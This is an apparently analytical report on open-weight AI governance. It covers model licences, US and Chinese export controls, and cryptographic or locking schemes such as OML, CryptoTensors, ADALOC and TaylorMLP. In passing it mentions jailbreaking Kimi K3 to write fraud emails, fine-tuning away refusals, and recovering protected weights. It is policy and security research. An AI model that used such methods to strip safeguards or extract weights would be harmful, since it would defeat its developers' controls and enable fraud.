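Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) made the best measurement of this loss in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected the licence labels of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that named those models, and checked that each program ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They found 136,375 software projects using 6,999 of the models, and compared each model's licence with the licences in the projects that used it.

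Of 362,424 links between a model and a project's licence, 128,568 (35.5%) were in conflict. In about 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, the category that covers use restrictions, and the project had a permissive software licence. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project that kept a licence of the same kind.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues counted a conflict whenever a project failed to carry forward an AI licence's terms. When they applied the European Union's compatibility rules for ordinary software to the same links, the rate was 3.2%. Some of their conflicts may also be harmless. A program that downloads a model from Hugging Face each time it runs does not redistribute the weights, and its MIT licence may be meant to cover only its own code. The study therefore does not show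 that a third of projects misuse models, but it is stronger evidence that people further down the chain won't learn of a restriction from the software they receive.

Carelessness explains much of this. The same group's later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), examined models labelled with permissive licences, which mainly require people to keep the licence text and notices. According to Yuskeselieva, the audit found that 95.8% of these models lacked the required licence text and only 5.75% of applications preserved a compliant notice from the model. Including a text file costs nothing, so few of these developers can have left it out to avoid a burden. People whom nobody is monitoring will probably comply even less with a term that costs them money.

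### Who the licence can reach

Moonshot's best defence is that it can watch cloud providers instead of every user. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own infrastructure, so most customers will go through a cloud provider. These providers are easy to find because they advertise. Moonshot has reportedly signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese company Chinasoft International announced one in July 2026.

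Business customers add to the pressure on hosts to sign an agreement. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, advises companies to treat the licence as the first legal question about an open-weight model and to check the licensing history of weights they get through an intermediary. A host without an agreement could lose customers who follow this advice, even if Moonshot never sued.

The licence can therefore constrain commercial hosts, at least large ones that want to keep their reputation. However, the evidence is skewed towards compliance, because hosts have reason to announce signed agreements but not to reveal that they are ignoring the licence. A host could also understate its revenue, or operate where Moonshot would struggle to bring a case. A signed agreement would not necessarily make a host screen its customers for misuse either, since the public licence only requires hosts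 to obey the law.

The licence places almost no obligations on a casual user. Someone who uses a published jailbreak to make Kimi K3 write fraudulent emails breaks the licence only if the fraud breaks the law, and then the criminal penalty is a much better deterrent than a civil claim by Moonshot.

The licence explicitly permits a skilled fine-tuner to remove the model's refusals and upload the result for others, provided the notice stays with it and no law forbids this. The main obstacle is the cost of hardware for a model of 2.8 trillion weights. Use restrictions like Llama's would at least give Moonshot grounds to demand that a hosting site remove the modified copy.

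A state may not need to break the licence terms. If the Chinese researchers who built a military chatbot on Llama had instead used Kimi K3 inside their own institutes, the business conditions would not have applied, and the remaining duty would have been to obey their own government's laws.

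## The US export licence for model weights and its exemption for published models

Unlike Moonshot's licence, an export licence binds people who never agreed to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, created the first one for model weights in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced models to the list of items that need a licence to leave the country, under control number 4E091. The Bureau worried that such models would help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and would support cyberattacks, foreign militaries and mass surveillance.

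### Which weights needed a licence

The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, meaning the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11 weights) × (1.56 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

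That is 38% of the threshold. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so the rule applied mostly to models that companies had not yet built.

Sending controlled weights to any other country required a licence. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the Bureau would normally approve applications for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and refuse the rest. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or those allies keep the weights in most other countries if the data centre met strict security standards. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the weights could not go to China, Russia or other arms-embargoed countries. The licence requirement also covered weights trained abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips.

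To prevent theft, the security standards required operators to store the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a well-defined API. For a closed model with files as large as Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, that threshold is about 100 kilobytes per second. A modest home internet connection of 10 megabits per second is about 12 times faster, so almost any ordinary file transfer would have exceeded the threshold.

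The rule exempted published weights, however much compute their training had used. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes two further exemptions that followed from this one. One covered closed models built on published weights, provided the extra training was small enough, but law firms disagreed about the limit. WilmerHale put it at 10^25 operations or 10% of the training compute, whichever was higher, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gave 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%.

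A closed model was also exempt if it had been trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model, so the threshold could rise. For example, an American company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer have needed a licence once a developer elsewhere published one trained with 3 × 10^26. The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. However, training operations are only a rough guide to strength, and a smaller model trained on better data may be more dangerous in a particular field.

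The government said it exempted published weights because their economic and social benefits currently outweighed their risks, which left room for it to change its position later. The year before, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* had similarly advised monitoring open weights for risks but not restricting them immediately.

### Why publication takes weights outside the rule

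US export law counts information as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting a file on an open website is enough. Most published information is exempt from export controls because foreigners can already read it and because the government is wary of licensing speech.

Under the 2025 rule, an American company would have needed a licence to email a controlled model to one customer in Brazil, and the Bureau would probably have refused it. Because published models were exempt, the company could have posted the same file on Hugging Face without a licence, making it available to everyone, including the Brazilian customer.

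WilmerHale points out that a model's status depends on its licence terms. Meta's first Llama probably would not have counted as published, since Meta approved each recipient and gave them no clear right to pass the file on. Llama 3.1, which anyone may redistribute, has a stronger claim to being published. The rule's guidelines for approved data centres exempted only "intentional publication", which would not protect a thief who posted stolen weights. Once the weights were circulating by torrent, the government could have prosecuted the thief but, like Meta in March 2023, would have had no way to get the file back.

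A future government could require a licence to publish model weights, though this requirement would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still advises building speech protections into any licensing system.

### What happened to the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement. In July 2026 the official record of the rule still listed a rescission as planned. Whatever its formal status, 4E091 has no practical effect in December 2026. Sanctions and the older controls on military users still apply, but publishing weights requires no licence.

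The Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reported that the department was concerned about a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. The government later removed the controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

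The 2025 rule restricted where model weights could go but let approved data centres sell the models' answers through an API. In June 2026 the government instead restricted the answers, while the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Whether sending someone an answer counts as exporting the model is legally unsettled.

### What a licence can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that most users depend on and few companies control. The 2025 rule and the events of 2026 suggest where these chokepoints might be.

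Before a release, only the developer has copies of the weights. A licence requirement at that stage can stop a sale to a foreign buyer and gives prosecutors grounds to charge an employee who takes the file. The requirement affects open-weight models only if it covers publication, which the 2025 rule deliberately exempted.

Governments can also control both the training and use of models through cloud companies. The 2025 rule included a warning to American providers that if they helped a company from outside the allied countries train a controlled model, the weights would probably end up abroad. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and to either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A government could also forbid cloud companies to host a particular published model. Such a ban would affect most customers of a model as large as Kimi K3,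 but it would do little to restrict small models that run on a laptop.

Export controls on chips limit who can run a large model as well as who can train one. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 12 of them just to hold the published files of Kimi K3. Answering queries takes more memory. The controls have no effect on chips that are already abroad, and NTIA warned in 2024 that open models could also undercut them by helping rival countries with their own research.

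Developers also sell updates, engineering help and hosting for the weights they give away. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies do this deliberately and that customers come to depend on these services. The services require a continuing relationship with the customer, so a government can interrupt them. If it did, the customer would still have a working model, but it would slowly go out of date.

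### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and its release in July 2026 set off an argument about Chinese open weights. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List in 2025, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. It is doubtful that a listing would have this effect on weights already online, because the Entity List mainly restricts what people send to the listed companies. After Kimi K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, and some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

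Start-ups objected first, in a letter of 22 July from the investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. The letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes the letter and raises the question of how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved and a European company then hosted. It also reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack on its servers.

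The larger industry letter followed two days later. The copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 250 signatories. They concede that open weights carry real risks but argue that closed models can also be stolen or fail unnoticed, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address unlawful copying through narrower laws that don't restrict ordinary distillation. Many signatories have money at stake, including chip makers, model hosts and companies that build products on open weights.

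Amodei, responding for Anthropic, also rejected a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using these models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will have more powerful AI than the United States, a risk that hardly depends on whether they publish the weights. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

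He disagreed with the signatories about who gains from wide access. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defenders would need years to make and distribute a response. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest. The Next Web points out that Anthropic is the only company in the argument that can complain of a direct injury, Moonshot's alleged distillation of its model.

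The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested, but Amodei's proposal for a compulsory safety test before release would work much like a publication licence. If an open-weight model fails the test, the only reliable remedy is not to publish it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China.

US policy has so far moved the other way. Tech Brew reported in August 2026 that a new White House framework for reviewing models' cyber abilities before release covered only closed models. One likely reason is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so a voluntary review would achieve little. A ban on open weights was still hypothetical in November, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

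### Beijing's own controls

China may restrict its open weights before the United States does. In July 2026, the Trivium China Podcast episode *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that the Chinese commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of weights and training data to other countries. Xi Jinping had just reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in a speech.

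Draft Chinese export controls followed in October. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats them as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models. It considers what that shift would mean for other countries' AI sovereignty (their ability to run AI without depending on a foreign power). In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as showing that Beijing can stop the outflow of open models, but sees no sign that it is doing so now.

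These controls could matter more than anything the US government does about publication. In mid-2026, US government evaluators judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Kimi K3 came out a month later. A US licence for publication would not have applied to either developer, but the Chinese government could stop their next releases.

### Does restriction move users out of sight?

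Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models may shift the danger elsewhere without reducing it. Gomes expects people who lose legal access and have no supervised alternative to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI.

The paper reports that US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. It also notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run compressed versions at home. It cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

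None of this evidence measures what happens when a government restricts open weights. The smuggling case shows that some buyers will break a law to get chips, but not how many others gave up or paid more for less. Hugging Face's collection grew while open weights were unrestricted, so restriction can't have caused the growth. Gartner's respondents were describing workplace bans on public tools, many of which are hosted services whose providers can monitor their users. Showing displacement would require figures from before and after a restriction, and preferably a comparison with somewhere that had none.

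The events of June 2026 come closer to a test. The day after the order against Anthropic, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Z.AI must have prepared the release before it knew of the order, although Lawfare called it the market's reply. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. National Law Review describes their rise as the work of 18 months, so a three-week shutdown explains little of it. The episode still makes the mechanism plausible, but it involved closed models whose use was monitored. People who leave those for a downloaded model are no longer monitored, and switching between two downloaded models causes no such loss of monitoring.

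A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let d be the share of risky use that continues elsewhere after a restriction, and m the danger of that use compared with before. The restriction lowers the total risk if:

d × m < 1

If 40% of the use moves (d = 0.4) and becomes twice as dangerous (m = 2), the total danger falls to 80% of its old level. If 60% moves, it rises to 120%. Gomes doesn't estimate d or m. For people who already run open weights privately, m is probably close to 1, since nobody was monitoring them before. It would be higher for customers of a host that screens for misuse. But d could also be close to 1 if only the United States acted and the Chinese models stayed online.

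Supporters of restriction can reply that delay has value even if everyone gets the model in the end. Just Security, in an article otherwise sceptical of export controls, accepts that they may gain time. Suppose a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models eight months after closed ones, and defenders need 12 months to prepare. They are exposed for four months, and a further three-month delay cuts that to one. If the defence takes five years, as it might for a new virus, the same delay cuts the exposure only from 52 months to 49. So delay helps most with software flaws that people can patch, while for the slowest defences it matters more to prevent publication altogether.

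Gomes accepts that licences and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain where there is no supervised alternative. Gomes would prefer to build the controls into chips. Restricting very little would be less demanding. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release in which a model's openness depends on its assessed risk. If most models stayed free to download, few people would have a reason to look for an illicit supplier, and the government could concentrate on the few models whose abilities justified contesting their publication.

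## Downloadable models that need a key: OML, CryptoTensors, ADALOC and TaylorMLP

A contract or an export licence doesn't change the model's file, so the file works just as well for someone who ignores the terms. Several research groups have tried to build the restriction into the file itself, so that anyone can download the model but only people with the owner's permission get full use of it.

OML proposes that the owner approve each question before the model answers it. CryptoTensors is a file format that encrypts the weights. ADALOC removes a small share of the most influential weights and treats them as the key. TaylorMLP replaces some weights with other numbers, so that the model gives the same answers more slowly.

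### OML: permission for each question

OML stands for "open-access, monetizable, loyal". *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea, which began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology.

"Open-access" means that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine. Cheng (2025), in *OML*, the slides for a talk on the project, distinguishes this from open-weight because users may get a working program without being able to read the weights inside. "Monetizable" means that the owner can charge for each use, and that a rational user would find it cheaper to pay than to cheat. "Loyal" means that the model gives a useful answer only after the owner has approved the request. An owner can collect a missed payment later, but Cheng argues that some harmful answers are too dangerous to allow even once.

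In the ideal version, each use has four steps:

1. The user's software turns the question into a short code that depends on its exact wording.
2. The user sends the code to the owner.
3. If the owner approves, it signs the code with a secret key and returns the result as a token.
4. The user runs the model locally on the question and the token. Without a valid token for that question, the model gives a poor answer or none.

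The proposal promises both privacy and control, which seem to conflict. If the code conceals the question, the owner can count and charge for uses but can't tell whether a question is dangerous. A hospital that runs the model locally to protect patient records loses much of the benefit if the owner can read its questions.

Attaching the check to the model is also hard. Cheng and colleagues reject a program that verifies the token and then runs the model, because the user has the whole program and can delete the check. They want the check so thoroughly mixed into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model.

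The OML paper defines two security goals against an attacker who has the model file and has bought some authorised answers. The attacker must not be able to build a separate model that answers new questions equally well, or to forge a token that authorises a new question.

Cheng and colleagues prove that perfect security is impossible against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because that person can learn what the model does from its answers, as in distillation. They also prove that a secure version exists if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from, but it is far too slow for large models.

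A third theorem limits how many authorised answers, N, the owner can safely give one attacker:

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error below which a copy counts as a successful theft, δ is the chance that the copying attempt fails, and c is a constant. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the limit about four times higher.

An attacker may still be able to copy the model while staying below the limit. The theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for one standard learning method, and a cleverer attacker may need fewer. For example, someone who starts from an existing open-weight model has much less to learn than someone who starts from nothing. The limit also conflicts with the business model, since a successful host would want to buy millions of answers.

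### Ways to build the check

Cheng and colleagues compare several constructions:

| Construction | How it controls use | Extra computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Scrambles the program to hide the check | Almost none | Experts can unscramble it |
| Trusted execution environment | Decrypts and runs the model in a protected part of the processor | Moderate | Users must trust the hardware maker |
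| Homomorphic encryption | Computes on encrypted weights, and the owner decrypts each answer | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times as much | Too slow for large models |
| Melange | Protects a small core strongly and obfuscates the rest | Depends on the size of the core | Only as strong as its parts |
| OML 1.0 | Catches unlicensed use afterwards | Almost none | Does not prevent use |

Obfuscation is ready to use, but the team expects a dedicated group of engineers to break it eventually. The hardware version was hard to apply to large models in 2024 because few graphics processors supported it, but more do now.

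Homomorphic encryption gives the strongest guarantee, but with a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost three hours. The user also has to send every encrypted answer to the owner for decryption, which lets the owner read it.

Melange, named after the French word for a mixture, tries to make theft expensive. The attacker has to buy enough answers to retrain the protected core:

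cost of theft = price per answer × number of answers + cost of training

If an attacker needs 10 million answers and the owner charges a tenth of a cent for each, the attacker pays $10,000. That would deter a hobbyist but not a company that wants to avoid training its own large model. The owner can raise the price, but then honest customers pay more too.

### Fingerprints: detecting use afterwards

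Cheng and colleagues built a version called OML 1.0, which provides the weights in usable form and adds fingerprints. A fingerprint is a secret question and response that the owner trains into the model. Cheng describes this version as OML "without Loyalty", because running the model no longer requires permission.

The spam filter's owner could similarly add a weight of 7 for the made-up word "florbent", which no real email contains. An email containing only that word would score 7 − 1 = 6. If a rival's filter also gives it exactly 6, the rival is probably using a copy. Anyone reading this short formula would notice the odd weight, but training spreads a language model's fingerprint across many weights.

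To enforce payment, the owner requires each commercial host to sign a licence and deposit money. The host must get a signed permission for every customer query. Checkers pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the secret response and the host has no permission for that query, the host loses its deposit.

If the host fails to report a share α of its queries and the checkers ask n secret questions, the chance of catching it is:

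1 − (1 − α)^n

This probability has the same form as the chance of a Llama leak, but here repetition helps the owner. With 50 questions, the owner has a 99.5% chance of catching a host that hides 10% of its queries, but only a 39% chance if the host hides 1%. The owner would need about 500 questions to raise the latter chance above 99%.

The owner needs many fingerprints because proving a violation can reveal the secret pair, which the host can then block. Cheng and colleagues put about 1,000 into a model with seven billion weights without much loss of accuracy. Cheng reports that later work put 24,576 into Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary fine-tuning removes some fingerprints, though at least half survived in tests with up to 2,000. If only 250 of the 500 questions still work, the chance of catching the host that hides 1% falls to about 92%.

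A host deliberately trying to defeat the fingerprints could do more damage by filtering out strange-looking questions, training a new model on the old one's answers, or averaging several copies with different fingerprints. In early tests, one fingerprinting method survived such averaging.

Even a fingerprint that nobody can remove only detects unauthorised use. It changes the model's responses to a few secret questions, and the weights otherwise work normally without a token. A checker also has to put a secret question to the suspected model, and can't do so if a fraudster runs it privately. Cheng lists private use and the inability to withdraw access among the method's weaknesses.

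### CryptoTensors: encrypting the weights

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach and encrypts the weights. Its format extends Safetensors, a common format for publishing models. A Safetensors file has a header that lists the model's tensors, followed by the tensors themselves. Each tensor is a block of weights, such as the matrix for part of a layer. Qwen3-8B has 399 tensors.

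The developer's software encrypts each tensor with its own random 256-bit key, using the standard AES cipher. It then encrypts these keys with one master key (a step called key wrapping) and stores the wrapped keys in the header. The header stays readable so that ordinary software can still find each tensor, and the developer signs the header so that any later change is detectable.

The header also contains an access policy. One part sets conditions for the machine that loads the model. The other sets the conditions under which a key broker, an online service that holds the master key, may release it. Loading works as follows:

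1. The loading software reads the header and checks the developer's signature.
2. It checks the machine against the local part of the policy, for example by collecting the device's identity or an attestation.
3. It sends the header and the results of these checks to the key broker.
4. The broker verifies the signature, checks the other part of the policy and, if the machine qualifies, returns the master key.
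5. When the model first needs a tensor, the software unwraps that tensor's key, decrypts the tensor and keeps the result in memory.

The local check is weak because users control the loading software and could alter it. The broker's check is stronger, since a user has no key until the broker sends it.

Zhu and colleagues measured how encryption affected file size and speed in six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Encryption added about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, so even the largest file grew by only 178 kilobytes. But in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, it increased the largest model's loading time from 8 seconds to 112. Most of the extra time probably went on copying data, because decryption accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds needed to load one large tensor. After loading, the encrypted model produced 42.9 tokens a second, compared with 43.1 for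 the unencrypted version.

The speed hardly changed because the computer was by then running an unencrypted model. An authorised user who controls the machine can therefore copy every decrypted tensor from memory into a normal file.

The developer can't reverse this through the access policy. If the developer tells the broker to stop releasing the master key, new machines can't load the file, but anyone who has saved the decrypted weights no longer needs the key. The policy could require an attestation from protected hardware, but the hardware would then have to keep the weights hidden.

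CryptoTensors protects a model's weights from people who never get the key. An intruder could steal the encrypted file, or the developer could post it on Hugging Face, without exposing the weights. But encryption also shrinks the secret that has to be kept, from more than 60 gigabytes of weights for the largest model to a 32-byte master key, which is short enough to write down by hand.

If all customers use the same master key, one dishonest customer can unlock the model for everyone who has downloaded the file. Separate keys would help the developer trace a leaked key, but a customer could still share the decrypted weights. Zhu and colleagues assume the broker is trustworthy, and their design does not cover how to protect the broker or distribute keys.

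CryptoTensors also lets developers encrypt only part of a model. Encrypting a tenth of the tensors in Qwen3-8B added only about 5% to the time it took to save the model. The paper does not test whether an attacker could retrain the encrypted tensors, which matters whenever most of a model is left readable.

### ADALOC: removing the influential weights

ADALOC depends on the answer to that question, because it publishes about 95% of the network unencrypted. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, rank the neurons in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights and use the top 5% as the key. The owner sets the key weights to zero before distributing the model, and an authorised user restores the original values.

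In the spam filter, the key could be the weight of 2 on "prize". Without it, the formula would give every email a score of −1 or less, so nothing would go to the junk folder. Restoring the weight would fully repair the filter.

With earlier locks of this kind, when an owner fine-tuned a locked model for a new task, the training also repaired the damage that the lock had done. In tests on three image-recognition tasks, models locked with three older methods could then reach 76% to 93% accuracy without the key. ADALOC avoids this by changing only the key weights during an update, so the owner can send customers a new key without redistributing the rest of the model.

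The results without the key are close to random guessing:

| Model and task | With the key | Without the key | Without the key, after an attacker retrains it | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 10 types of clothing | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 10% |
| ResNet-152, 10 types of object | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% | 10% |
| ResNet-152, 100 types of object | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1% |
| Vision Transformer, 100 types of object | 81.4% | 1.2% | Not tested | 1% |
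| BERT, four types of news story | 87.2% | 25.3% | Not tested | 25% |

In the retraining tests, the attacker had up to 20% of the task's data. Authorised users sometimes lose a little performance as well, because the update is restricted to 5% of the neurons. On a tweet-sentiment test, the language model DeBERTa scored 66.2% after such an update and 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the lock works, based on an upper limit on how much a network's outputs can vary. If the owner removes a share α of the weights in each of L layers, the main part of that limit shrinks to at most (1 − α)^L of its original value. Removing 5% of the weights in each of 50 layers would shrink it to at most 0.95^50, or about 8%. But a classifier chooses the category with the highest score, so shrinking all the scores equally would not change its choice.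 The measured accuracies are therefore better evidence than the formula.

The ADALOC paper doesn't consider attackers who break the protected hardware that stores the key, and it assumes that the key does not leak. It also excludes attackers who exploit their knowledge of how ADALOC selects the key. This is a serious omission because the selection rule is public and the zeros in the locked model show where the missing weights belong.

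The team tested only retraining attacks and relied on the analysis of an earlier lock for the others. They did not test any generative models, which are the subject of most disputes over open weights. The limit on the attacker's data may also be unrealistic for language models, because ordinary text is plentiful, unlike the private hospital scans a thief might struggle to find.

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a design for phones and other small devices, uses a related method. It withholds the strongest mathematical patterns in the weights and restores them for authorised users through small add-ons, which adds less than 1% to the computing. In a test on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the lock reduced a score for how well images match their prompts from 0.267 to 0.118. Fine-tuning the locked model on 100,000 samples raised the score to 0.231.

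Ahn and colleagues describe this as far below the original, but the fine-tuning recovered about three-quarters of the lost score. They claim only practical resistance to such attacks and offer no formal proof of security.

Both designs also need somewhere to hide the key from the customer. Wang and colleagues suggest a trusted execution environment and say an application typically has around 10 megabytes of secure memory. At two bytes per weight, 5% of a model with eight billion weights takes up 800 megabytes, 80 times as much. If the customer instead puts the key in ordinary memory, they can copy the complete model. Changing the key in a later update protects only the new version. The other weights stay the same, so someone with the old key can still restore the old model.

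### TaylorMLP: the same answers, more slowly

TaylorMLP gives everyone a slow version of the model and reserves the fast one for authorised users. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, a separate team from ADALOC's, apply it to parts of a language model called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. In simplified form, one step in an MLP calculates:

output = w × f(z + b)

The number z comes from earlier in the model, f is a fixed curve called the activation function, and w and b are weights. A Taylor series approximates a curve near a chosen point, z₀, by adding up powers:

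output ≈ θ₀ + θ₁(z − z₀) + θ₂(z − z₀)² + …

The coefficients θ₀, θ₁ and so on combine w with the height, slope and higher derivatives of the curve at z₀ + b. The developer publishes these coefficients in place of w and b.

Suppose f is the exponential function, w is 2, b is 0.3 and z₀ is 0. The first four coefficients are 2.70, 2.70, 1.35 and 0.45. If z is 0.5, the true output is 4.45. One term of the series gives 2.70, two give 4.05, three give 4.39 and four give 4.44. The user gets close to the right answer without seeing w or b, but each extra term requires more arithmetic.

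The developer uses this extra work to slow the model deliberately. Llama 3 8B normally took 0.031 seconds per token and averaged 44.0% on four tests. With only the first term, its score fell to 20.7%. With powers up to the fourth, the score returned to 44.0%, but each token took 0.134 seconds, about 4.3 times as long. Mistral 7B needed powers up to the eighth and ran 8.7 times more slowly.

Wang and colleagues intend this as a trial version. A bank could test the model on confidential records without sending them to the developer, then apply for permission to use it at full speed. Once the bank is authorised, the developer hands over the original weights. TaylorMLP no longer protects those weights, and Wang and colleagues recommend using watermarks, which are hidden identifying marks, to detect misuse.

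The slowdown is a modest obstacle to misuse even if the coefficients stay secret. Llama 3 8B would take about 67 seconds instead of 16 to write a fraudulent email of 500 tokens. A fraudster could wait or rent about four times as many machines, and the delay makes no difference to someone who wants a single dangerous answer.

To test whether attackers could recover the hidden weights, Wang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers and tried to retrain them. The retrained Mistral 7B averaged 7.8%, compared with 46.1% for the original. This shows that retraining from the data they used is hard, but an attacker would have the published coefficients and could work from them directly, so the test does not show that the coefficients conceal the weights. The team called reconstruction infeasible but did not prove it.

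### What a secure release would have to prove

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, argue that designs like this need definitions as exact as those in cryptography. They define each kind of security as a game in which the developer trains a model and releases a protected version, and an attacker with limited computing power tries to achieve a stated goal. The design is secure if every such attacker has only a negligible advantage.

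In the weight-recovery game, the attacker receives the protected version and wins by producing weights almost identical to the originals. To win the efficient-inference game, the attacker must produce the same answer as the protected version with less computation. The second game is a stricter test of the protection, because an attacker might find a shortcut, such as storing the numbers less precisely, without recovering the weights.

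The third game, indistinguishability, tests whether the protected version reveals anything about the original weights. The attacker sees two different sets of weights trained on the same data, plus a protected version of one of them, and has to say which one it came from. Guessing at random is right half the time, so Yang and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as:

2 × |probability of a correct answer − 1/2|

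An attacker who is right 50% of the time has an advantage of 0, and one who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

Preventing weight recovery is the weakest of the three protections, because a design that fails to prevent it also fails the other two tests. An attacker who recovers the weights can compare them with the two sets in the indistinguishability game and identify the right one, and can also run the model at full speed.

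TaylorMLP fails all three. Its coefficients contained enough information to undo the protection, and Yang and colleagues recovered nearly all the protected weights in every model they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion weights. The recovery took little computation and ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

The argument about efficient inference assumes that recovering the weights and using them once takes less time than running the slow model once. This can be false for a short answer, because recovery can take several minutes. But an attacker has to recover the weights only once. If recovery takes 10 minutes and saves 50 seconds per answer, the attacker breaks even after 12 answers.

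The indistinguishability test may be too strict for any useful design, because a protected model is supposed to give the same answers as the original. An attacker with enough computing power to run the protected model and both candidate originals could give all three the same inputs and see which original matches. Designers might need a weaker test that lets the answers reveal something about the original but not its weights.

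Yang and colleagues advise designers to state which attackers they expect, prove security from recognised assumptions, and then invite people to attack the implementation. They also want designs that work with existing software.

### What each design hides, and for how long

The designs protect different things at different stages:

| Design | What it hides | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
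| Ideal OML | The model's ability to answer unapproved questions | Everyone except the owner | Until someone defeats the check or buys enough answers to train a copy |
| OML 1.0 | Only the fingerprints | Hosts and other users | Until a test or leak reveals them |
| CryptoTensors | The encrypted weights | People without the master key | Until a machine whose user can read its memory decrypts them |
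| ADALOC | The most influential 5% of neurons | People without the key | Until the key leaks or someone retrains the missing part |
| TaylorMLP | Some of the MLP weights | People using the trial version | No longer, since an attack on it is public |

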